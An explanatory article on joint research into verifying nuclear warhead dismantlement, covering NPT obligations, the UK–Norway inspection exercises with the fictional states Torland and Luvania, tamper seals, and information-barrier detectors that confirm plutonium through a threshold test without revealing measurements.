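# Joint research by nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states on verifying warhead dismantlement

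## Why can a country without nuclear weapons not simply watch a warhead being taken apart?

A visitor from a country without nuclear weapons who was free to watch and measure everything would learn something about how to build a bomb, and the treaty that governs the spread of nuclear weapons forbids the owner to give that help and the visitor to receive it. Verification of warhead dismantlement means letting outsiders check that a state has really taken apart a nuclear weapon it agreed to give up. No treaty has yet put it into practice. The United States was already running field tests of it in the 1960s, and in 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began the first joint research on it between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Larger partnerships followed, and all of them have had to work around the same obstacle.

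### From missile to storage vault

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, as opposed to the missile or aircraft that carries it. The outline of how one works is public. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo that the London research group VERTIC published in 2010, describes it in general terms. Most modern warheads have at their center a pit, a ball of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both, surrounded by conventional high explosive. When the explosive goes off, it squeezes the pit and starts a nuclear chain reaction, which sets off fusion in a separate component called the secondary. Engineers call all the parts essential to the detonation the physics package. The pit matters most to an inspector. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report by Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation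 (VCDNP), notes that size, weight and explosives are not enough to identify a nuclear weapon, and that the kilograms of plutonium or uranium inside distinguish it.

In the United States, the military first retires a weapon, separates it from its missile or aircraft and puts it in Defense Department storage. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the weapons plants, then takes it to Pantex, a plant in Texas. Staff there check it with radiation detectors within 72 hours of arrival, and they X-ray it before work starts to look for cracked explosive or a switch in the wrong position. In a disassembly bay, workers strip off parts such as the tail fins, the parachute and the firing system and lift out the physics package. They then take the package to a cell, where they separate the explosive, the secondary and the pit. The job takes between five days and three weeks, depending on the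 type of warhead and how busy the plant is. Pantex burns the explosive in the open air, sends the secondary to a plant in Tennessee, and disfigures other parts whose shape might reveal secrets. It stores the pit on site in a steel container.

Russian practice is harder to describe from public sources. Cliff and colleagues reconstruct a similar sequence, in which a directorate of the Ministry of Defence takes custody of the retired warhead and moves it, usually by rail, to a central store and later to a plant. Workers there take it apart in concrete cells. Other plants reduce the uranium to shavings, convert it to oxide and dilute it. The plutonium probably remains in storage until Russia can use it as reactor fuel.

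The US Department of Energy counts a warhead as dismantled once its explosive has been separated from its nuclear material. The pit may still be whole at that point, and a state that kept it could in principle reuse it. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a group of states with and without nuclear weapons, therefore places dismantlement at steps 6 to 10 of a longer process, with work for inspectors before and after.

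### The duty to disarm and the ban on helping

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has been in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state (non-weapon state) and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

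Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". They also undertake "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive or make nuclear weapons, or "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. A careless inspection could therefore put both the warhead's owner and the inspecting state in breach if it revealed how to make a weapon.

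Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on measures to end the nuclear arms race and bring about nuclear disarmament. It also commits them to negotiate a wider treaty that would eliminate other arms as well, "under strict and effective international control". The article sets no date for any of this, and *Understanding the text of the treaty*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, describes the commitment to disarm as vague and undefined.

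None of these three articles mentions inspecting a warhead, so the case for outside inspectors has to be inferred from them, mostly from Article VI. If disarmament is every party's responsibility, as the Norwegian defence scientist Steinar Høibråten argued in *NWS and NNWS* (2011), a talk on the British–Norwegian work, some form of international verification is necessary. The alternative, he pointed out, is that everyone else just trusts the weapon states to disarm. At a workshop described by Mayhew and colleagues, participants from non-weapon states made the same complaint, that when two nuclear powers inspect only each other, the rest of the world has to take their compliance on trust. The complaint has some force, because Article III already requires inspection of all the nuclear material in non-weapon states' peaceful activities, while the treaty contains no matching duty for the five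 weapon states.

Inspection between two nuclear powers is easier to manage and more reciprocal, as Mayhew and colleagues concede. It is also legally simpler, because Article I's ban on assistance covers only help to non-weapon states. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union let American scientists take full, unfiltered measurements of an operational warhead aboard a Soviet naval vessel on the Black Sea. The same offer to Norwegian scientists would have conflicted with Article I. Cliff and colleagues doubt that any state would allow such measurements today.

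How far that ban reaches is partly a matter of interpretation, because the treaty does not define assistance. Norway and the United Kingdom, the first two governments to work on the question together, stated in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) that inspectors could not have unrestricted access to warheads, because such access would breach both sides' non-proliferation obligations and expose national-security secrets. They did not conclude that non-weapon states must be excluded. The members of the IPNDV judge that inspection teams can include people from non-weapon states without breaching the treaty, according to *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons*, a text from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. On this view, the hard part is deciding what those inspectors may see.

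### Two kinds of secret

A host has two different reasons for hiding things, and they do not always cover the same facts.

Proliferation-sensitive information is anything that would help someone design or build a nuclear weapon. Measurements of a warhead's radiation can contain such information. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, and the materials packed around them weaken and distort that radiation on its way out. Mayhew and colleagues explain that these distortions can in principle reveal the warhead's interior structure, so an inspector with a detailed enough reading could learn part of the design without opening the casing.

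Other information is secret because it bears on the host's own security. Detailed, current data on where a state keeps its weapons would be very useful for checking an arms agreement. Although it would not help anyone build a bomb, it would be just as useful to an enemy choosing targets.

Many facts fall under both headings, and one agency often guards them all. The US Department of Energy's page *Preventing the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* describes the department's task of identifying weapons-related information that it must protect to keep adversaries from developing such weapons, alongside its guidance on information critical to national security. The distinction still matters for joint work because different people can lift each kind of secrecy. A government can decide by itself to tell an ally where a depot is, but not to help that ally with weapon design, because it owes its promise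 under Article I to the other parties to the treaty.

The United States tried to measure how many secrets are exposed as inspectors see more. In Field Test 34, between June and October 1967, teams of inspectors monitored the destruction of weapons at four American nuclear plants. The organizers presented 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, and varied the size of the teams and the access each had. The inspectors' confidence rose with access, but so did the number of classified items exposed, a rise that Cliff and colleagues describe as exponential. This makes it hard to settle the matter by letting inspectors see a little more, because the last gains in confidence expose the most secrets.

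Facts that are harmless on their own can also become sensitive in combination. A warhead's size and weight each reveal little about its inside, but together with a radiation reading taken through the casing, they narrow down what it could contain. Military secrets can leak in the same way, since somebody who has noted enough serial numbers can begin to estimate how many weapons a state has built. In the British–Norwegian rehearsal of 2009, inspectors negotiated for building plans, physical measurements of the weapon and serial numbers. A host that judged each request separately could approve every one and still give the secret away, so Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that hosts agree to requests only "in principle" until all of them have been made.

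### What the inspectors have to find out

A team of inspectors checks the claims of the host, the state whose warheads and facilities are under inspection. The process starts with a declaration, the host's formal statement of what it holds and what it will dismantle. The agreement then obliges the inspectors to follow an object called the treaty-accountable item, which may be a complete warhead or only a component. In the 2009 rehearsal, it was the pit of a mock bomb.

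Inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared. Norway and the United Kingdom point out that if the host does not declare the mass of plutonium in the weapon, the inspectors' equipment cannot test whether enough of it is there. A fuller declaration would allow better tests, but it might contain secrets. Høibråten warned that a declaration with too little in it leaves the inspectors without trust or confidence. The two sides therefore start bargaining over secrecy when the declaration is drawn up, before any inspectors travel.

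Once on site, the inspectors need to satisfy themselves about the identity of the object, its custody, and the possibility of diversion.

Identity means that the object is what the host says it is. A state that wanted to keep its weapons could present a dummy containing some radioactive material and take that apart instead. To rule this out, inspectors have to measure the object itself, which could reveal secrets about the weapon's design. This is hardest for the first object the host presents, because the inspectors have nothing to compare it with. Specialists call this the initialization problem.

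Custody means keeping the same object under watch from then on. Over several days it passes through different containers, rooms and vehicles, and the inspectors cannot stay beside it the whole time, especially while workers have it open. Seals, cameras and repeated measurements have to cover the gaps. The resulting unbroken record is the chain of custody.

Even if the right container arrives in the right store, the host might have diverted nuclear material along the way, carrying it off in a shielded box while the inspectors were outside. The inspectors therefore sweep the rooms for radiation before and after the work, and check what goes in and out during it. Like the seals and cameras, these precautions reveal less about the weapon than measuring its contents does, but they can reveal a good deal about the building and its guards.

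Success on one of these does not make up for failure on another. For example, if the object was a dummy from the start, a perfect chain of custody shows only that nobody tampered with it.

### What the old treaties counted

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a limited precedent for verifying warhead dismantlement. They were meant to maintain a military balance, and in particular to ensure that neither side could disarm the other in a surprise attack, so they focused on counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the treaties dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed accounting rules, and left out stored warheads because a weapon in a depot cannot be used in a surprise first strike.

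START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads on them. New START, signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. Inspectors could visit bases and check, among other things, how many warheads a missile was carrying. But a warhead that was taken off its missile and stored no longer counted as deployed, and inspectors did not track whether its owner dismantled it, kept it or later put it back. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, inspectors verified the destruction of missiles and their launchers, but not of warheads. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), VCDNP's summary of its report, states that no treaty has yet made warheads the subject of verification.

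South Africa is the closest to an exception. It gave up its small arsenal voluntarily, and in the 1990s it granted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, access "any time, anywhere". The agency used that access to reconstruct the programme's history and confirm that it had ended, but by then there were no warheads left to dismantle. The experience is of limited use for a country that would dismantle only some of its weapons and would want to keep protecting the designs of them all.

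The methods of the missile treaties do not transfer easily either. Satellites can spot a missile silo or a submarine but are much less useful for something as small as a warhead, so inspectors would have to rely more on going inside facilities. Mayhew and colleagues add that hidden warheads matter more as arsenals shrink. Hiding a tenth of 100 warheads would change the balance far more than hiding a tenth of 4,000.

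Even the older kind of counting lapsed when New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which marked six months without the treaty on 5 August in the Moscow daily Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a time and that Washington was not interested. Two days after the expiry, the arms-control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned in *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement on what might come next. President Trump has said he wants a new, modernized deal that includes China. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits.

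The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed that the text contains no steps toward limits on arsenals. The text also does not mention dismantling or inspecting warheads. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and that Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals.

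## What happened when Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection?

Britain and Norway had no treaty on dismantling warheads, so they invented one, and their experts rehearsed three visits under it between 2008 and 2010. For the first two, the planners told both sides to cooperate, and the inspectors finished with high confidence in what they had seen. For the third, the planners told the hosts to put security first. The inspectors got into the building but learned too little to plan how they would monitor it.

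### How the British offer found a partner

Britain began this research alone. In 1998 the new Labour government promised in its defence review to develop ways of verifying cuts in nuclear weapons. Starting in 2000, scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the laboratory that makes Britain's warheads, spent five years on the problem. They took radiation measurements of real British warheads, then tried to work backwards from the readings to see how much they revealed about the warheads. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2005), the programme's final report, concluded that inspectors could use some of these techniques only behind an information barrier, meaning equipment and procedures that take a secret measurement and show only an agreed result.

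Britain presented that report at the 2005 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, which the treaty's members hold every five years, and offered to work with any interested non-weapon state. The conference ended without an agreed document, amid complaints that the weapon states had lost enthusiasm for disarmament.

The offer also suited the government at home. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, links it to the Labour Party's long dispute over Britain's nuclear weapons. In March 2007, as the work with Norway was starting, more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against their government's plan to keep those weapons. Verification research gave ministers something to show the sceptics. Plant calls this explanation rather cynical and incomplete, but he has no doubt that it was a significant part of the motive. The same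 year, the Foreign Secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory".

Norway took up the offer and began by criticizing the British work. As Cliff and colleagues recount, a Norwegian study group set up in 2006 found the British papers somewhat fragmented and too focused on available technology rather than on what verification needed. Its other objection, which shaped the later work, was that scientists in weapon states had done nearly all the work on information barriers, so other countries might not trust the results even if the equipment performed perfectly. The group wanted non-weapon states involved in the design from an early stage.

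In early 2007, the two sides met and agreed on an unclassified programme with two strands, one on an information barrier and one on inspections. The British Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for it. AWE did the British work. The Norwegian participants were the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority and NORSAR, an institute specializing in seismic monitoring.

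VERTIC joined as independent observer. Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009), in *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, list its tasks as evaluating the work, reporting on it, advising the two governments on how to proceed and explaining the results to the public. VERTIC was not a detached auditor. It had helped to start the exchange in late 2006, and in 2010 its funders included the Norwegian foreign ministry and the British Foreign Office, although an American foundation paid for the report on the exercises. Even so, the history by Cliff and colleagues, which VERTIC later published, records several embarrassments that the two governments left out of their own paper.

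### Torland, Luvania and the Odin bomb

In the planners' story, the Kingdom of Torland has nuclear weapons and the Republic of Luvania does not. Torland announces that it will dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invites Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. The work counts as complete once the bomb's plutonium pit is in a monitored store. Høibråten gives the Odin a fictional yield of 30 kilotons. The planners wrote a procedure for verification under a treaty they called the Portland Pact, but they never wrote the treaty itself. They also gave both countries histories, economies and security worries, and gave Torland a record of past nuclear tests.

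Britain and Norway still had to obey the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they took precautions against passing on anything useful to a bomb-maker. They held the exercise in Norway and swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the hosts in Torland and Britons playing the inspectors from Luvania. According to the Norwegian radiation authority, now called DSA (2009), the planners built their fictional weapons complex around existing buildings of two research institutes at Kjeller. They laid it out using simple, generic parts that any weapons complex might have, such as a receipt area, a dismantlement area and a store. Inside the mock bomb, they used a source of cobalt-60 in place of plutonium, because this radioactive isotope can't be used to make a nuclear bomb.

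Swapping roles also let each side see the problem from the other's position. The drawback was that the Norwegians did not know what a real warhead's secrets were. Cliff and colleagues explain that the Norwegians protected whatever they judged most worth protecting. The exercise could therefore test how hosts go about guarding secrets, but not whether they would have succeeded with real ones.

The teams first met within the exercise in December 2008, a month after a dry run had shown that much remained to be done. On this familiarization visit, the inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they could do when they returned. The negotiations were about managed access, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* defines as a process for giving people without security clearance access to sensitive facilities under an agreed procedure.

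The British inspectors wanted two safeguards against tampering at every stage, so that if one failed, such as a seal, the other would still show whether anyone had interfered. They also asked to point the information barrier at the bomb while it was outside its container, which would have shown that the reading came from the bomb and not from another object in the container. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape.

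The visit ended with an agreement in principle that had many gaps. To fill the gaps, the planners wrote minutes of an imaginary meeting and sent them to both teams, but many of the British players later admitted they had not read the minutes.

### The visit of June 2009

The second visit covered the bomb's dismantlement, which took several days. Each morning the teams met at the inspector station, a room in the low-security part of the site. The inspectors could use their own computers, write reports and talk among themselves there, but the hosts controlled nearly everything outside it.

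The hosts had asked each inspector for a short curriculum vitae in advance, for mock background checks, and they now compared it with proof of identity. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches and were searched with a metal detector. The teams then simulated a change into clothes supplied by the hosts. These precautions were partly meant to stop anyone from removing tiny samples of material. Cliff and colleagues note that the inspectors could not bring in paper tissues, although several had severe colds. Each inspector received a numbered notepad and a pen. The hosts collected both at the exit and read the notes before releasing them.

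In the high-security area, guards and escorts accompanied the inspectors, sheets covered sensitive objects, and markings showed where the inspectors could not go. The hosts supplied all the instruments, since an inspector's own detector might secretly record more than the two sides had agreed. But a host could also rig its instruments to give false readings. The teams only simulated the two checks that a real inspection would need: authentication, which assures the inspectors that the equipment gives true readings, and certification, which assures the host that it doesn't reveal secret information.

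Before work began on the bomb, the inspectors swept the dismantlement rooms with two hand-held monitors, one for gamma rays and one for neutrons, because it is harder to shield a hidden object from both. They put seals on the inside of the rooms right after the sweep. From then on they checked every person, tool and container that crossed the boundary, except sealed containers that the hosts had declared to hold the bomb or its pit. After the dismantlement they swept the rooms again. If the rooms were clean before and after, and nothing radioactive had left by any other route, the pit had to be in the declared container.

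A few inspectors saw the bomb's outer casing and compared it with serial numbers and dimensions in censored documents. The rest of their evidence came from outside closed boxes. While the bomb was in its transport container, the information barrier showed a green light, meaning that the declared material was there. The hosts then took the bomb out and opened a hatch to reach the pit. Mykkeltveit (2012), in NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary*, includes photographs of both steps. According to the captions, the inspectors could not watch either.

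At agreed points the hosts presented the pit again, each time in a different sealed container, and the inspectors looked for another green light. The inspectors checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors, and a container could leave only if it held nothing radioactive. The information barrier gave a green light all four times the teams used it.

The seals had to hold overnight and whenever the inspectors were elsewhere. The hosts supplied the seals and might have had identical spares, so the inspectors mixed ordinary glitter into an adhesive and put some on each seal at the inspector station shortly before use. The flakes set in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. The inspectors photographed each pattern, photographed it again later, and switched quickly between the two pictures on a screen. In this method, called blink comparison, a flake that has moved seems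 to jump. The method worked very well, though the participants disagreed about how far to rely on human eyes, and the governments suggested automating it.

Cameras were the other safeguard for these periods, although the teams only imagined them. The hosts agreed that the cameras could point at ceilings and at exit doors that would stay out of use. They were needed sooner than planned, when an employee who didn't know about the exercise pulled on a door and disturbed the seals. The inspectors turned to the imaginary footage, which gave an innocent explanation. The episode is a fair argument for having a second safeguard, but it is little evidence of how well a real camera would have worked.

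### Peeling seals and missing escorts

Some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls, and inspectors cannot easily tell a seal that has peeled off from one that somebody has removed. Other seals were in such awkward places that the inspectors struggled to photograph the glitter. The inspectors needed many seals, which took a long time to attach and check, and they found the vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. Norway and the United Kingdom thought that the seals might be adequate for short periods but not for long ones, when a host state could use all its resources to find a weakness. Cliff and colleagues suggested research on enclosures that would show tampering anywhere on their surface, so that inspectors could protect a whole box or work area without sealing every opening.

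The covered tools were a harder problem, and neither team solved it. The hosts covered some of the equipment for taking the bomb apart so that the inspectors would not see it, and the inspectors could not seal it because the workers needed it. But a sheet that hides a tool can also hide a shielded box for carrying plutonium away, or a radioactive source for fooling a detector.

The hosts also had too few staff to escort the visitors and help with the measurements at the same time, and some employees were unsure which job was theirs. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some inspectors could take measurements unwatched. The agreed plan was for the hosts to take every measurement while the inspectors watched, but Cliff and colleagues report that, because of misunderstandings, the inspectors took them all. That account may be overstated, since a photograph in Mykkeltveit's report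 shows a host operating the information barrier while an inspector watches. Still, both governments acknowledged the lapses in supervision. At a real weapons plant, an unsupervised reading of a warhead's container could expose the information that the barrier is meant to protect.

The two sides also argued, at times heatedly, about access. The Norwegians accused the British of asking for more access just to see how much they could get. The Norwegian team's policy was to grant a request unless it found a security or proliferation reason to refuse. The team's head of security bitterly opposed this policy and wanted the inspectors to justify each request.

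### How much the good result was worth

Both teams were pleased with the exercise. The inspectors reported that they had used every technique they thought necessary to maintain the chain of custody, and they called the hosts' cooperation "exemplary". They had high confidence that the objects declared as the Odin bomb had gone through the declared process, but none of their measurements could prove that the object was an Odin bomb. The hosts were satisfied that they had revealed no secrets and had met their non-proliferation obligations.

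The exercise was not a hard test of either judgment. Nobody on the Norwegian side tried to cheat, whereas the American field test of 1967 had included fake weapons. The inspectors' high confidence is therefore not evidence of how often the procedure would catch a host who was hiding something. They also had a reason to want a good result, because as the visit went on they became more aware that the outside world would judge their work and felt growing pressure to deliver the inspection they had agreed to. The hosts' satisfaction is hard to reconcile with the unsupervised measurements, and the only secrets they could have lost were invented.

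Cliff and colleagues thought the inspectors could have only "some confidence" that the warhead had been dismantled, and that the hosts' openness had helped raise the inspectors' confidence to high. Openness makes evidence easier to gather, but friendliness is not itself evidence of where the plutonium went, and a state that planned to cheat would have good reason to be friendly.

The two governments judged that a weapon state and a non-weapon state could do this research together without spreading dangerous knowledge. This conclusion has good support, since the teams completed the programme with generic buildings and a harmless source. The British also said that the Norwegians had challenged some long-standing British opinions. The governments' other main conclusion was that a non-weapon state should be able to help maintain the chain of custody in a real dismantlement, although they said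 this depends on equipment that did not yet exist in a usable form. Cliff and colleagues add that British aims were limited from the start. Britain mainly wanted non-weapon states to understand how complicated dismantlement is, and regarded workable inspection procedures as a bonus.

### A less helpful host

The buildings at Kjeller were not high-security sites, so the teams had kept the exercise's security and safety rules light. To test the effect of stricter rules, they moved the exercise to Britain in December 2010, this time with the British as hosts and the Norwegians as inspectors. The teams used a low-security building on an AWE site that had no role in dismantling warheads, and AWE's staff added the checkpoints and searches of a real weapons plant.

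*The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, the official account of this exercise, reports that the players kept the same fictional treaty and documents as before, but the planners changed the host's character. They described the new Torland as inexperienced with inspections, concerned above all with security, and inclined to react to requests instead of offering help. They expected a confrontation, and would consider the exercise a success if it fully explored how security affects an inspection.

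The exercise covered only a familiarization visit to the building where the bomb would first arrive. The Norwegian team, some of whom had worked as chemical-weapons or nuclear inspectors, spent the first day asking for what they needed to plan a later inspection.

| What the Norwegian inspectors asked for | How the British hosts answered |
|---|---|
| Maps and building plans | No: the layout was part of the site's physical security |
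| A satellite-navigation reading to confirm the location | No: not even the hosts' own staff could take one |
| Details of how the bomb would travel | No: the vehicles and timetable were especially sensitive |
| Information on how the container was built | No: the container helped to protect the bomb |
| More about the bomb's design than the declaration gave | No: Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it |
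| A reading of the building's background radiation | Not yet: it might reveal what went on there, so technical experts should discuss it |
| A trial of seals on the container | Yes, if the hosts supplied and attached them |

The refusal to discuss the bomb's design was the only one based on the ban on helping others build a bomb. Most of the other refusals were meant to protect the site. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom suggested that treaty partners could share some details of how they protect their facilities, keep those details from the public, and change their security arrangements to compensate for the disclosure.

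The hosts said that explosives and radiation regulations further limited the visit to four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. They offered two visits so that everyone could see inside. According to the official account, the hosts also liked these limits because a small, short visit is easier to control. Inspectors can hardly dispute a safety rule, and they cannot tell when the hosts are also using it as an excuse.

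On the second day, the teams discovered that they had different ideas of what the 75 minutes covered. The inspectors took "the facility" to mean the room with the container in it, while the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing used up a good part of the time. Once inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, away from the walls and the container. Only one of them could go up to the container, to check the seals.

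The trial of the seals was more promising. The hosts put out a selection, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. The inspectors took one set away to dismantle and examine. The other went into a clear plastic bag, which the hosts carried and the inspectors were meant to keep in view. A host who had tampered with the seals could not have known which ones the inspectors would test. The procedure gave both sides some confidence, but the inspectors lost sight of the bag at several points on the way into the building. In a real inspection, the host could have swapped the seals at one of those points.

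The Norwegians got a general idea of the building but not of how the work there fitted into the rest of the dismantlement. Because they had not seen plans or the adjoining areas, they could not identify the routes by which a host might divert nuclear material, or work out where seals and detectors would be needed. They also knew too little about the container to judge whether a seal on it would work. They formally met their objectives but had low confidence in the results. Høibråten concluded more hopefully a few months later that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security facility if the procedures are rigorous and elaborate. That is true, but access was not much use to the Norwegians without the information they needed to plan an inspection.

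### Why the host's attitude mattered so much

It is fairer to compare this one-day tour with the December 2008 visit than with the long visit of June 2009. The December visit had the same purpose and used the same documents, and it ended with a monitoring plan that both sides accepted in principle. But the site, the players and the level of security differed between the two visits, as did the host's instructions. The planners also scripted the host's reluctance, so the exercise cannot show how a real weapon state would behave or how much of the lost confidence came from attitude alone.

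The two exercises show that the same rules could allow a host to be either helpful or obstructive. The British hosts in 2010 were obstructive without breaking the fictional treaty. The inspectors' confidence in 2009 had therefore depended on goodwill that the rules did not guarantee, and a real treaty would have to survive changes of government and disputes over other issues.

Norway and the United Kingdom reached much the same view in 2015. They still saw a cooperative host as an advantage, but wrote that only agreed, unambiguous procedures could protect against a change in either side's behaviour. They recommended defining terms such as the names of buildings, holding long discussions before anyone travels, and planning several visits. They also wanted the plant to include inspectors' access in its standard procedures. Getting every domestic regulator to approve this could take a long time,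 but a host that improvises is likely to be extremely cautious and restrict the visit more than necessary.

### Twelve more countries

In December 2011 the partners held a three-day workshop in London for 12 non-weapon states, with the United States attending as an expert on verification research. They had invited countries that had already shown an interest, so the audience was probably more sympathetic than a random selection of states would have been. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's official report of the meeting, *The UK - Norway Initiative*, the delegates thought the Torland scenario was realistic but warned that real inspections might be more hostile than the cooperative one it depicted.

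The delegates all accepted that inspectors could never be completely certain, but none could say how much confidence would be enough or how to measure it. They also considered a plant built specially for dismantling warheads under inspection. Cliff and colleagues had thought the idea worth serious consideration, because inspectors could check such a building against its plans before any warhead arrived and would not disrupt other work. The delegates thought that the cost would very probably be prohibitive and that many of the technical problems and restrictions would remain.

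The participants believed that the Norwegians' excellent English had helped the project. They still suggested a glossary, because two teams can use the same word for different things, as the Norwegians had found when their 75 minutes started too early. Several countries said that the world would not trust a verification system that excluded non-nuclear-weapon states, although the delegates recognized that including them had risks as well as benefits.

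Britain and Norway decided to keep their project between the two of them, but they offered the other countries encouragement and advice for any new initiative. The two continued to develop the information barrier, and from 2013 they ran exercises with students to study what makes inspectors confident.

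## How can a detector confirm plutonium without revealing the measurement?

A detector can record all of a warhead's gamma rays if the equipment around it shows inspectors only whether the plutonium meets an agreed standard and deletes the rest of the data. Britain and Norway built a device that does this, and it has worked on real plutonium in the laboratory. Getting both sides to trust it is harder, because whichever side checks the equipment last could alter it.

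### What gamma rays show about plutonium

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a graph called a spectrum, in which those energies appear as peaks. Peaks at the energies of plutonium-239 show that this isotope, the main ingredient of weapons plutonium, is present.

The sizes of the peaks also indicate the mixture of isotopes. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which builds up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Weapon designers want little of it, because it emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. A low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is therefore a sign of weapons-grade material.

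Specialists often calculate the ratio from two neighbouring peaks, at about 642 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy) for plutonium-240 and 646 keV for plutonium-239:

ratio = (C₂₄₀ ÷ C₂₃₉) × (k₂₃₉ ÷ k₂₄₀)

Here C is the number of gamma rays in a peak, minus the background, and k is the known average number of those rays that one atom of the isotope emits per second. The container absorbs nearly the same share of the rays at both energies, so the loss cancels out. The calculation therefore doesn't require the container's thickness or the total mass of plutonium.

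The detector has to separate two plutonium peaks that are only about 4 keV apart. A germanium crystal can do this, but sodium iodide, a common alternative, would merge them into one. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) measured that sodium iodide spreads a single energy near 662 keV by 6.8%, or about 45 keV.

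A host may want to keep the exact ratio secret, partly because the mix of isotopes can help identify the reactor that made the plutonium. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes a warhead's isotopic composition as a military secret and notes a widespread view that Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid disclosing it. The full spectrum is even more sensitive because it can also reveal part of the warhead's design.

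A threshold reveals much less. If the treaty requires the ratio to be below 0.10, a pass shows only that the plutonium's ratio is below 0.10, which the host has already declared. The threshold must be fixed in advance, because inspectors who could repeat the test at 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 would soon have a good estimate of the actual ratio.

### From the detector to the light

In the British–Norwegian device, a gamma ray that strikes the germanium crystal produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. An electronic unit records the pulses and builds the spectrum from them. Its processor then finds the peaks, calculates the ratio and compares it with the threshold. The light is green if the declared material is present, and red if it is absent or there is too little of it. Norway and the United Kingdom explained in 2010 that the unit provides no other information and deletes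 all the data it has collected as soon as the light comes on.

A red light is hard to act on because it appears both when the container is empty and when a genuine item is behind too much shielding. A green light does not prove that the object is a warhead.

The secret part of the system has to include the comparison with the threshold as well as the detectors. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a design paper from Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, puts both entirely inside the barrier. The operator can reach the display, the controls and the power supply, so nothing classified may pass through them.

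AWE built one copy of the British–Norwegian device, and two of the Norwegian institutes built another from the same joint design. The device is fairly cheap and light, runs on a battery, and uses replaceable modules and standard commercial components. Kütt and Glaser identify the main chip as an ATmega2560, a small 16-megahertz microcontroller, and note that the partners published the software and most of the circuit diagrams.

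The partners also wrote the program in two languages, Ada and assembly, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions do the same mathematics. Ada is a high-level language that people can read fairly easily, but a separate program, called a compiler, has to translate it into the binary code that the chip runs. A corrupt compiler could add instructions that appear nowhere in the Ada text. Assembly language corresponds almost line by line to the chip's own instructions, which leaves less translation to trust, but the text is longer and harder to follow.

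Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving what a program can and cannot do, could help with either version. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) described one way to apply them to the British–Norwegian work. The problem was still open in 2024, when Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States was looking for suitable tools. The laboratory's paper *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (2024) describes the goal as proving that the code in a device does what it should, "no more and no less".

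### Cobalt, plutonium and laboratory standards

The four green lights in the 2009 exercise came from an easy test. The device had to recognize cobalt-60, which has two strong, widely separated peaks, and it did not have to calculate a ratio. The exercise showed that people could carry the equipment around a site and use it under escort, but not whether it would work on plutonium.

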